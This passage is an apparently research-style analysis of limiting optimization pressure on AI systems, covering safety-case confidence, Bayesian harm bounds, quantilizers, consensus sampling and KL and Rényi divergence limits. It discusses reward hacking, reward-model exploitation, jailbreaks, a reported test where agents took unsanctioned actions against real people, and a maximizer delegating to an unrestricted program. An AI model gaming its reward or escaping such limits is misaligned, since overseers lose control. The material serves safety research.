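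Doubts accumulate quickly in a long argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. One method adds up the doubts about each claim, so if overall confidence must be 95% and one claim is at 95%, every other claim must be certain. By the same method, an argument with 30 equally doubtful claims needs 99.97% confidence in each one to reach the 99% overall confidence assumed in the paper's running example.

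When judging how likely an estimate is to be seriously wrong, an operator should give most weight to how accurate similar estimates have proved. A 1% chance of serious error might be fair for a short calculation that several people have checked and compared with accident records. It would be far too optimistic for a harm rate that depends on an assumed distribution tail, as the worst of Parulekar and Liu's estimates do, and has no other support.

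### Independent second estimates

A second argument helps if it can be sound even when the first is not, as in the black hole analysis. Suppose two arguments each support the low harm rate, and each has a 1% chance of being unsound. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the model-error allowance drops from 10 to 0.1 in a million. But if a shared mistake accounts for a tenth of each argument's 1% chance, the chance that both are unsound is 1.1 in 1,000, and the allowance drops only to 1.1 in a million.

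In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright compare the usual informal reasoning for combining arguments to the reasoning for running several versions of a program in case one has a fault. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that earlier recommendations to add a second argument gave no guidance on how much it helps. An estimate of the harm rate built from separate steps is likely to have different weaknesses from one based on a count of past accidents, but two simulations that share a dataset may have the same weaknesses.

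Asking several assessors separately can also reveal doubts that one analyst would miss. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts how often a nuclear safety function would fail when needed. Three distrusted the system and gave it a very high failure rate, while the others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands. An operator who averaged these answers into one smooth curve, or dropped the three as outliers, would lose the most useful result, which is that some experts distrusted the system.

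Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and using two opposing teams, one trying to demonstrate a risk and the other trying to estimate it objectively. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they offer no data for this.

### The harm rate if the model is wrong

The probability of harm if the model is wrong is harder to estimate than the chance that the model is wrong. The most cautious choice is to treat harm as certain in that case, as in the worst case for rates above a 95% bound. A 1% chance that the model is wrong then makes the overall probability of harm at least 1%, even with no selection. This is at least ten times the tolerance in the running case. An operator who wants to use the system therefore needs a reason to believe that harm would be far from certain even if the model were wrong.

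For a reference distribution of ordinary actions, we can often use experience to set an upper limit on the rate of harm. If firms have carried out 3,000 comparable trading plans without causing a crash, a crash rate much above 1 in 1,000 is unlikely, whatever mistakes the detailed model contains. This is a reasonable basis for the figure in the running case, but the operator can't also use the same 3,000 plans to reduce the probability that the model is wrong.

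Experience is less helpful when the conditions of use change. *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity test run with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). This is a reason for caution when conditions change, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm and could not say how likely such behavior is in other settings, so 8% is not a rate to use in the formula.

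### Bounding harm by the worst plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that does not need a separate probability of model error. Its example is a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could be wrong about a danger, but if the committee uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability. When the theories are not equally plausible, the committee can ignore those that the data have made very unlikely.

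To apply this, the operator lists hypotheses about the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates on the data with Bayes' theorem. The operator then ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable, and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and everything ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues proved the following:

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from any hypothesis still on the list.

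The proof depends on the true hypothesis keeping enough probability. Each new observation multiplies the odds of a rival hypothesis against the true one by the probability the rival gave that observation, divided by the probability the true hypothesis gave it. When the true hypothesis generates the observations, this ratio averages at most one, so a rival's odds can rise by luck but don't rise on average. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's probability therefore doesn't rise on average either. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, like a gambler's stake in a fair game. So with probability at least 95%, the true hypothesis never falls below a twentieth of its prior probability, and a small enough α keeps it on the list.

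This works even if the data are not independent. Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler result for independent data, in which the operator finds the hypothesis with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. With enough data, that hypothesis's prediction bounds the true chance of harm, but the theorem includes no estimate of how much data is enough.

Suppose an operator considers three possible harm rates: 1 in 10 million with prior probability 90%, 1 in 100,000 with 9%, and 1 in 1,000 with 1%. For 95% confidence whichever is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. With α = 0.0004, clean draws have this effect:

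| Clean draws | Probability of 1 in 100,000 | Probability of 1 in 1,000 | Mean rate (per million) | Worst plausible rate (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 11 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 0.37% | 4.7 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 0.007% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 600,000 | 0.03% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The highest harm rate on the list, 1 in 1,000, is removed after about 3,200 clean draws. If it were the true rate, the chance of that many clean draws would be about 4%, which is within the 5% the theorem allows. The bound falls in steps, and it permits no selection before the first step because a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 already equals the tolerance.

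Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds and learned their rewards as it went, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked options whose estimated chance of explosion was too high. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near one, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the mean probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

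That result is a little disappointing, because the method's guarantee holds only at very small values of α. The game had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so 95% confidence would require α below 0.00005. A realistic set of hypotheses would be much larger, and the prior probability of the true one would be much smaller. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

### When the truth is not on the list

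The theorem requires the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer gives a prior probability of one half to its landing heads 70% of the time, one half to its landing heads 30% of the time, and therefore zero to its being fair. Getting ten more heads than tails, which is common in 100 tosses, makes the odds about 4,800 to 1 in favor of the 70% hypothesis. A later run of tails reverses them. The observer will become nearly certain of each wrong hypothesis again and again and will never settle on either.

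*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, argues that this requirement largely defeats the purpose of the bound. The operator would have to solve much of the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve in order to confirm that some hypothesis on the list describes the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm. The critique also says the guarantee has no approximate version that applies when the list contains no such hypothesis.

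The second claim needs a qualification. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, probability shifts toward the hypotheses that predict the observations most nearly as the truth would. But this helps little with rare harms, because they hardly affect how well a hypothesis predicts ordinary data. Two hypotheses can fit a million safe observations almost equally well and still differ a hundredfold on the probability of a crash.

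In the three-rate example, the bound depends heavily on which hypotheses are listed. Suppose the harm rate is 1 in 10 million under test conditions but 1 in 1,000 in use. No hypothesis in the table allows for this, so after 600,000 clean draws the bound is too low by a factor of 10,000. If the operator adds this hypothesis with a prior probability of 1%, the bound is correct, but no number of clean tests can rule the hypothesis out, so the operator can never permit any selection. The sound-or-unsound calculation gives the same possibility a weight of 1%, which adds about 10 in a million to the estimated rate. This allows some selection but does not guarantee that the true rate is below the estimate.

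The stricter answer may be right for a harm that nobody could recover from, and it also helps when the record of harm is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one that predicts actual harm and one that predicts only recorded harm. Their predictions are identical as long as the recording works, so the data can't distinguish them, and with a small enough α both are very likely to stay on the list. A method that kept only the best-fitting hypothesis might drop the one that predicts actual harm.

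Bengio says in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the method assumes a sufficiently broad prior. He hopes that more computing power will bring a neural network's estimates closer to the exact Bayesian answer and tighten the bounds without endless data. But if the prior omits the true hypothesis, more computing power can't correct the error, because even the exact answer would be based on the wrong set of hypotheses. A broader prior is more likely to include the true hypothesis, but it leaves less probability for each one, so the operator must use a smaller α and keep more of the alarming hypotheses.

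In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define the safety of a non-agentic AI predictor relative to the Bayesian answer rather than the truth. They acknowledge that this answer can be wrong if the hypotheses, data or prior are inadequate. An operator who used such a predictor to estimate a harm rate would still need an allowance for model error from another source.

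### Invented numbers and endless doubt

A critic may say that the 1% chance of error in the running case is invented. This is a reasonable objection, because that number largely determines the result. A 0.1% chance of error gives a total of 2.4 in a million, and a 10% chance gives 101 in a million. A skeptic could also block any system by imagining a mistake and assigning it a 1% probability, which sounds modest but may be far too high for a far-fetched mistake.

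Leaving out the probability that the model is wrong amounts to setting it at zero, which the record of human calculation doesn't support. Bishop and colleagues expect safety cases to keep needing expert judgment because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. An operator can at least constrain that judgment by using the failure rate of similar estimates to set the probability of error, and evidence that doesn't depend on the model to estimate the harm rate if the model is wrong.

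The operator can also work backward, as Ord and colleagues did for the collider. To use a ratio cap of 1,000 in the running case, the operator needs a total harm rate of at most 1 in a million. If the chance of a serious mistake is 1%, the harm rate given a mistake must be at most 1 in 10,000, even if the model's own mean harm rate is zero. Other people may find that claim easier to judge than a total harm rate given to several decimal places.

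Ord and colleagues discuss whether their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. That reply covers actions with no plausible route to disaster, but it doesn't apply to running an optimizing system, where stronger selection is known to make hidden harms more likely.

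The argument for this allowance may also be wrong, which threatens a regress. Ord and colleagues apply this concern to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that readers should accept a report's one-in-a-billion figure as it stands, the remaining 10% would raise the overall probability to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

The regress is also finite for a harm rate, because the rate can't exceed one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the allowance of 10 in a million should be ten times larger, a 10% chance that the result should be ten times larger again, and so on. Each layer adds about 9 in a million, and the series ends after five increases, when the rate reaches one. The average over all the layers is 55 in a million. An operator with this much doubt about the allowance should use the larger figure, which is about five times the total without the extra layers.

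## Turning the harm bound into a limit on selection

Once the operator has settled on a harm figure u, the permitted ratio cap is the tolerance divided by that figure:

c = t/u

bits of selection = log₂(t/u)

The figure used for u can be the mean rate, an upper credible bound, or a mean that includes a model-error allowance. In each case, a tenfold increase in u divides the cap by ten, which lowers it by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Making the tolerance ten times stricter has the same effect.

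### The limit in the running case

| Harm figure used | Harms per million draws | Ratio cap c | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Mean rate | 1.4 | 706 | 9.5 |
| 95% bound | 4.4 | 226 | 7.8 |
| 99% bound | 21 | 47 | 5.6 |
| Mean with a model-error allowance of 10 per million | 11.4 | 88 | 6.5 |
| Mean with a model-error allowance of 100 per million | 101 | 10 | 3.3 |

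An operator who trusted the median harm rate would allow 13.3 bits of selection. Using the mean rate instead lowers the limit by 3.8 bits. Allowing for a 1% chance that the model is wrong, with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in that case, lowers it by another 3.0, to 6.5 bits. The limit is based on the mean with this allowance because it is larger than the 95% bound. The system may therefore take the best of 88 samples, or draw from the top 1.1% of the reference distribution.

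If the best guess is right, this restricts selection far more than necessary. At a true harm rate of 1 in 10 million, a cap of 88 keeps the probability of harm below about 1 in 110,000, which is over a hundred times safer than the operator asked for.

The last row appears to allow more selection than it does. Suppose the allowance of 100 per million comes from a 10% chance that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. The operator then can't be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. An operator who wants both that confidence and an acceptable overall probability of harm has a cap of 1 and can't select at all.

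### When the cap falls below one

With the same median and a log spread of 2, there is almost nothing left:

| Harm figure used (s = 2) | Harms per million draws | Ratio cap c | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Mean rate | 770 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 95% bound | 195 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 99% bound | 4,500 | 0.22 | none |

The model-error allowances hardly matter here because the mean rate is much larger than either of them. If the spread rises slightly further, to about 2.05, the cap based on the mean also falls below one.

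No system can respect a cap below one while carrying out every task. Its probabilities and those of the reference distribution both add up to one, so it can't make every action less likely than the reference distribution does. A cap below one means that even imitating the reference distribution would exceed the operator's tolerance for harm.

With a cap of 0.22, the operator could have the system imitate the reference distribution on 22% of tasks and decline the rest, which would bring the harm per task offered down to 1 in 1,000. But each task the system carried out would be as dangerous as before, so this meets the tolerance mostly by including declined tasks in the average.

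A better response is to check whether the estimate is too pessimistic. If traders have worked this way for years, existing records may rule out the highest harm rates. After 10,000 clean draws, the 95% bound of 19 in a million becomes the larger figure and permits a cap of about 53, or 5.7 bits, up from less than half a bit.

### How much selection the task needs

A permitted cap is useful only if it is high enough for the task. Let g be the share of reference draws that are good enough to use. A ratio cap of c limits good actions as well as harmful ones, so the chance of choosing a good one is at most c times g. To choose a good action every time, the cap must be at least 1/g.

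If only one draw in 1,000 is good enough, the system needs a cap of 1,000, or about 10 bits. Only the median row in the first table allows that. The system would succeed at most 71% of the time under the mean rate, 23% under the 95% bound, 9% under the mean with the smaller allowance, and 1% with the larger allowance.

These are upper limits, and a quantilizer reaches them only if it scores every good action above all the others. Best-of-N sampling does somewhat worse even with a perfect score, because the N samples may not include a good action. The chance that they include at least one is 63% with N = 1,000, and raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 samples, or 11.6 bits.

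The two requirements combine into a simple test. The system needs a cap of at least 1/g and may have at most t/u, so the task is feasible only if:

u/g ≤ t

With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the reference distribution must therefore produce at least 1,000 good draws for every harmful one. In the running case, with the smaller allowance, it produces about 88. This comparison is often easier to think about than bits, and it shows that a very low harm rate does not help if good actions are just as rare.

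A reader replying to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* made a similar point in defense of quantilizers. He thought they were meant for cases where the reference distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. Those conditions exclude many of the tasks people would most like to give a powerful optimizer. If one human plan in a million would solve a problem, the operator needs 20 bits of selection, and the harm figure would have to be below one in a billion.

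### The price of another bit

More testing is the most obvious way to raise the cap. With 95% confidence, n clean draws limit the harm rate to 3/n, so by themselves they permit a cap of:

c = t × n/3

In the running example, 3,000 clean draws allow imitation with no selection, and 3 million allow a cap of 1,000. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of clean draws required.

Early in testing, prior evidence reduces the number of draws needed to reach a given cap. If the operator combines the tests with the lognormal prior and uses the 95% bound, 100,000 clean draws raise the cap from 226 to about 450, while the draws alone would support a cap of only 33. After 10 million clean draws, the cap is about 7,700 with the prior and 3,300 without it.

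Those figures leave out the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose again that this chance is 1%, and that a fifth of it comes from mistakes no test would expose, such as a broken harm detector. The first 100,000 clean draws raise the cap from 88 to about 380. It then falls to about 350 after a million draws and about 210 after 10 million, because a very long clean record makes it more likely that the test is broken. In this case the operator should stop after roughly 100,000 draws and spend the remaining money on checking the detector.

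The harm figure is a sum of terms, so reducing a small term barely raises the limit on selection. Halving a term that makes up a share w of the total raises the limit by log₂(1/(1 − w/2)) bits. In the running example, the model-error allowance is 88% of the total, so halving it adds 0.8 of a bit, while halving the other 12% adds less than a tenth of a bit.

| Change to the running case | Harm figure (per million) | Ratio cap | Bits gained |
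|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 88 | – |
| Halve the median harm rate | 10.7 | 93 | 0.1 |
| Narrow the log spread from 1 to 0.3 | 10.1 | 99 | 0.2 |
| Halve the chance that the model is wrong | 6.4 | 156 | 0.8 |
| Add a second, largely independent argument for the estimate | 4.5 | 221 | 1.3 |
| Observe 100,000 clean draws | 2.7 | 377 | 2.1 |

(The second argument is one that shares a tenth of the first one's chance of error. It lowers the mean to 2.5 in a million, so the 95% bound, 4.5 in a million, becomes the larger figure and sets the limit.)

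Hiring experts to refine the log spread therefore wastes money until somebody reduces the model-error term. The priorities reverse when the spread is 2, because the mean rate inside the model is then 770 in a million, and a second argument that removed the whole model-error allowance of 10 would make almost no difference. The operator should look for records or run tests first, because even a few thousand clean draws would remove most of that mean.

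### A safer reference distribution

The operator can also change the reference distribution. In the trading example, they could exclude every plan that involves a very large sale. This might lower the harm rate even if the detailed model of crashes is wrong, so it could reduce both terms. If it halves both, the limit on selection rises by one bit.

However, the excluded plans may include many of the good ones. If harmful and good draws both become ten times rarer, the operator may apply 3.3 more bits of selection but also needs 3.3 more bits to find a good plan. Excluding plans is worthwhile only if it raises the ratio of good draws to harmful ones.

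Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a way to build a safer distribution from several models when nobody knows which of them are safe. The operator has k models, believes that at least s of them are safe, and chooses a number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. A model chosen at random proposes an output.
2. The algorithm finds the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output.
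3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.

The algorithm abstains if it has accepted nothing after R rounds. When a faulty model proposes a harmful output that the others would almost never produce, the s smallest probabilities the models assign to that output are tiny, so the algorithm nearly always rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that the probability of harm is at most R times the average for the s safest models.

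Suppose two of three models have a harm rate of 1 in 10 million and the third has a hidden fault that raises its rate to 1 in 1,000. An operator who picks a model at random faces a harm rate of about 1 in 3,000, which permits a cap of 3. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 limits the rate to 1 in a million, which permits a further cap of 1,000, a gain of 8.4 bits. But if all three models were already safe, the guarantee would be ten times weaker than for any one of them alone, so the method would lose 3.3 bits.

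The method also works only if the safe models often agree. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures the overlap between the models and is 1 if they are identical. With ten rounds, the method abstains 3% of the time if the overlap is 0.3, but 90% of the time if it is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method also fails when most of the models have the same fault. They think this is likely for some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

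### How much selection is useful

Further bits of selection may not improve quality even when the harm bound permits them, because the score may stop tracking quality well before selection reaches the cap.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives the best degree of selection for a simple case. An agent can settle in any of many states, and high rewards are common. A small share x of the states are corrupt, so their rewards look high but may be worth nothing. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the threshold with the best guarantee is 1 − √x. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the threshold is 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward. An agent that always took the highest observed reward could lose nearly all of the maximum reward.

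That threshold keeps at least the top 3.2% of states, so it uses at most 5 bits. Making corrupt states ten times rarer adds only 1.7 bits, half as many as the harm bound would allow, because the agent balances lost opportunities against corrupt rewards. The threshold also allows up to a 3.2% chance of ending in a corrupt state. That chance is sensible when the harm is a wasted attempt, but it is 32 times the tolerance in the running case. An operator shouldn't use a threshold chosen for average performance to limit a severe harm.

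Carey tested quantilizers that kept 50%, 25%, 10% and 1% of the human demonstrations, or 1 to 6.6 bits of selection. (The paper's description of its methods gives a narrower range, 50% to 12.5%.) In Hopper, almost all of the improvement over imitation came at the strongest setting. Stronger selection raised the faulty score in Mountain Car without making the quantilizers better than imitation, and it had no clear effect in Video Pinball. The best setting was the strongest available in one task and no selection in the other two. These results are from 2019, with only five training runs per setting, and they don't suggest a value of q that works well in general.

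Recent experiments with language models show the decline more clearly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small model answer math and reasoning problems and used a separate reward model to choose the best of up to 512 answers, which is 9 bits of selection. Accuracy on grade-school math problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

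They reduced the fall with a penalty for unusual answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual ones, and the method subtracts the prediction error from the score. With the penalty, accuracy on the grade-school problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On the harder reasoning problems, adding the reward model to the penalty lowered accuracy at N = 512 from 22.1% to 11.0%. Improving the score in this way gives the operator more benefit from the same number of bits, but it doesn't raise the permitted cap.

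*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the number of samples, n, at which average true quality peaks. The operator collects a set of answers, obtains both the usual score and a more trustworthy judgment of each one, and uses them to calculate n. The paper also reports a theorem that, as n increases, average true quality either rises steadily, falls steadily, or has a single turning point.

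The theorem as stated is too general. If true quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases, average quality under best-of-n can do the same as n increases. For example, let u be an answer's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be u − 1.7757u² + 0.9237u³. Average quality is then 0.139 at n = 1, 0.148 at n = 2, 0.140 at n = 10 and 0.146 at n = 100. The theorem holds when true quality has a single peak as a function of the score, which is probably the usual case. Even so, an operator should check several values of n before assuming that the first peak is the highest.

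The operator should use the lower of the peak and the permitted cap. Even after finding the peak, the operator still needs the harm calculation, because a harm that happens once in 10 million draws has almost no effect on average quality in a calibration sample.

### The short-output objection

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is only a maximizer restricted to short outputs. Given a numbered list of random draws from the reference distribution, a maximizer can pick one from the top fraction q by looking through roughly 1/q entries and outputting the number of its choice, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. Apart from a small constant, a maximizer with that many bits of output therefore performs at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, they argue, a plan that takes b bits to specify should turn up about once in 2^b random plans, so a quantilizer with slightly more than b bits of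 selection can match the best b-bit plan. Researchers had already judged restricting an AI system's output to be an unsatisfactory way to control it, so the critics conclude that quantilizers fail too.

The first half of the argument is correct and explains why bits are a natural unit for selection. Kalai and colleagues prove a related result, that an output from their sampler can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information. The maximizer in this argument, however, can only use its bits to choose from a list that the reference distribution has produced. With 6.5 bits, it chooses among about 88 plans that human traders might have made, while a maximizer that could write freely would have enough bits to type about one character.

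The reverse argument relies on a reference distribution of random plans, in which every short plan is fairly common, but not all short plans are common among human actions. A command that sabotages an exchange might take only 40 bits to write, which would give it a one-in-a-trillion chance among random strings, but traders may be far less likely than that to issue it. Equal performance also doesn't imply equal safety, because two systems can score equally well by choosing very different plans.

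A maximizer restricted to short outputs could use one to start another program that has no such restriction. MIRI notes that a quantilizer, by contrast, will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre by the standards of its reference distribution. More exactly, it is at most c times as likely to do so as the people it imitates. An operator worried about delegation can treat it as a harm event and estimate its rate separately.

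The critics are right that a small number of bits is not safe in itself. In the running case, 23.3 bits of selection, only about three characters of ordinary text, could make a crash certain even if the median is correct. If the reference distribution consisted of random computer commands, nobody would have grounds for assuming a harm rate of 1 in 10 million. Most draws would also do nothing useful, so the operator would need many bits of selection to get any work done, with no evidence that even a few were safe.

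## Average divergence limits, long plans and repeated use

The rule c = t/u assumes that every action has a cap on its ratio and that the system makes one choice for one task. Language model developers usually limit an average over actions instead. Many tasks also need a long series of choices, and a deployed system may carry out thousands of tasks.

### Limits on KL divergence

When developers train a language model to maximize a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities, weighted by the new ones:

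D = Σ S(a) ln(S(a)/R(a))

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a ratio cap also limits the KL divergence, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. But a limit on KL divergence does not cap the ratio, since a low average can include one action with a very large ratio.

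To find the worst case, sort the outcomes into harm and no harm. This grouping can't increase the divergence, so if the optimized system causes harm with probability h, then:

h ln(h/p) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

To guarantee that h is at most t, the operator must keep D below the value of the left side at h = t. For small probabilities this is about t × (ln(t/p) − 1). With the median harm rate in the running case, the limit is:

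0.001 × ln(10,000) − 0.001 = 0.0082 nats

The KL limit is 0.0044 nats when p is 4.4 in a million (the 95% bound) and 0.0035 nats when p is 11.4 in a million (the mean with the smaller model-error allowance). Uncertainty about p affects this limit much less than it affects a ratio cap, because the KL limit depends on the logarithm of p. Raising p from the median to 11.4 in a million lowers the permitted ratio cap from 10,000 to 88, but lowers the KL limit only by a factor of 2.4.

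However, the limit is tiny at every harm rate. A system could use up the full 0.0082 nats by imitating human traders on 999 tasks in 1,000 and choosing a crash-causing plan on the other one. The crash becomes 10,000 times more likely, a log ratio of 9.2, but this adds less than 0.01 nats to the average over all tasks.

A system held to such a limit would be almost useless. A limit of 0.0035 nats would let a success rate of 50% rise to 54% at most. If only one reference draw in 1,000 is good enough, the success rate could rise from 0.1% to about 0.5%, whereas a ratio cap of 88 would allow up to 8.8%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that a KL penalty must be weak for training to get a model close to the best achievable reward, and that a weak penalty also permits large deviations. In experiments on continued training, *ARMOR* (2026) found that a very strong penalty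 suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones.

Researchers often use a simpler bound called Pinsker's inequality. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it to show that the probability of harm can change by at most √(D/2). This bound is correct, but it doesn't use the fact that p is small, so it would lower the limit in the running case to about 2 millionths of a nat. The result also assumes a fixed distribution of prompts, so a KL divergence measured on training prompts guarantees nothing if the prompts in use are different.

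The mean rate is still the right input for an overall probability of harm. The operator can average each action's chance of harm over everything that might be true about the world, and the inequality then applies to those averages.

### Best-of-n sampling and bounded rewards

Best-of-n sampling has a large KL divergence even though its ratio never exceeds n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio for each answer as n × P^(n−1), where P is the share of reference answers that score no higher. The usual formula for the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.5 nats for n = 88.

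Best-of-88 has a divergence of 3.5 nats, a thousand times the KL limit of 0.0035 nats, yet it meets the same tolerance. An operator who knew only the divergence would have to allow for a probability of harm as high as 36%, because all of the divergence could come from making the harm more likely. Best-of-n instead spreads the divergence over all the high-scoring answers.

The formula can also overstate the divergence. One example in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely answers, and its true divergence stays below 0.7 nats however large n becomes. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that the formula is nearly exact for language models, because each of their many possible answers is unlikely. An operator who relies on the ratio doesn't need to know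 how accurate the formula is.

Training with a KL penalty can also cap the ratio if the reward is bounded. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales. If rewards run from 0 to R, no ratio can exceed exp(R/λ), so a cap of 88 requires λ to be at least 0.22 × R. *SAGE* (2026) uses this solution to show that training can do little to make rarely rewarded outcomes common, which is a drawback when those outcomes are successes. The cap holds only for the exact solution, which real training may not reach.

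### When rewards have no upper limit

If the reward is unbounded, a policy can get an extreme reward with only a small KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* rewards, where extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. A policy can imitate the original model almost always and take an action with an enormous reward a small fraction α of the time. If the original model took such actions with probability q, this adds only about α × ln(α/q) nats to the KL divergence. With ever larger rewards and smaller fractions, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. All of the extra reward may come from errors in the reward model.

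They then tested two open-source reward models and found mostly light tails. The best token sequence that their search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This gives some reassurance about runaway rewards in those models, but not about rare harms. That sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340, compared with −16 for a plan that one trader in 10 million would choose. Using that plan 1% of the time would add only about 0.1 nats.

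### The Rényi family

KL divergence and the ratio cap are two ends of a range of limits called *Rényi divergences*. The divergence of order α, for α above 1, is:

D_α = ln(Σ R(a) × (S(a)/R(a))^α) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Higher orders put more weight on high ratios. For order two, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a simple harm bound:

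h ≤ p + √(p × (1 − p) × (exp(D₂) − 1))

With a fixed order-two limit, a hundredfold rise in a small harm rate raises the worst-case harm about tenfold. The next table gives the largest permitted value of each measure in the running case, in nats:

| Harm figure used | Harms per million draws | Log of the largest ratio | Order-two divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 0.0082 |
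| 95% bound | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.20 | 0.0044 |
| Mean with model-error allowance | 11.4 | 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.0035 |

Best-of-88 has an order-two divergence of about 3.8 nats. At a harm rate of 11.4 in a million, this guarantees a probability of harm below 2.2%. The KL divergence gives a bound of 36%, and the largest ratio gives 0.1%, so an operator who can enforce a ratio cap should do so. The order-two limit is a fallback for systems whose largest ratio is unknown or very large but whose high ratios are known to be rare.

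*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows up Kwa and colleagues' result by showing that a Rényi limit of any order above 1 prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. It also derives the best policy under such a limit. At order two, that policy drops every action that scores below a threshold and weights the rest by how far they exceed it. The weights become more equal as the order rises, and at infinite order they are all the same, which makes the policy a quantilizer.

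In the experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme rewards better than a KL penalty did, and kept the training reward closer to a more trusted measure of quality. Some of the tests used deliberately added heavy tails, and others used attacks on the reward model. The results are about average reward, so an operator still needs the harm bound for a rare event.

### Imitating a trusted person

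The reference distribution is often a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit relative to such a model may not keep a system's behavior close to human behavior. In a new situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions people would never take, because it can't rule them out. An optimizing system can then seek out those actions. For example, if the imitator gives a simple, dangerous strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000, adopting it adds at most 6.9 nats to the total KL divergence, however long the system follows it.

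Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. More training data raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

They tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those the original model also predicted silence. A limit of 10 nats produced the same behavior less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

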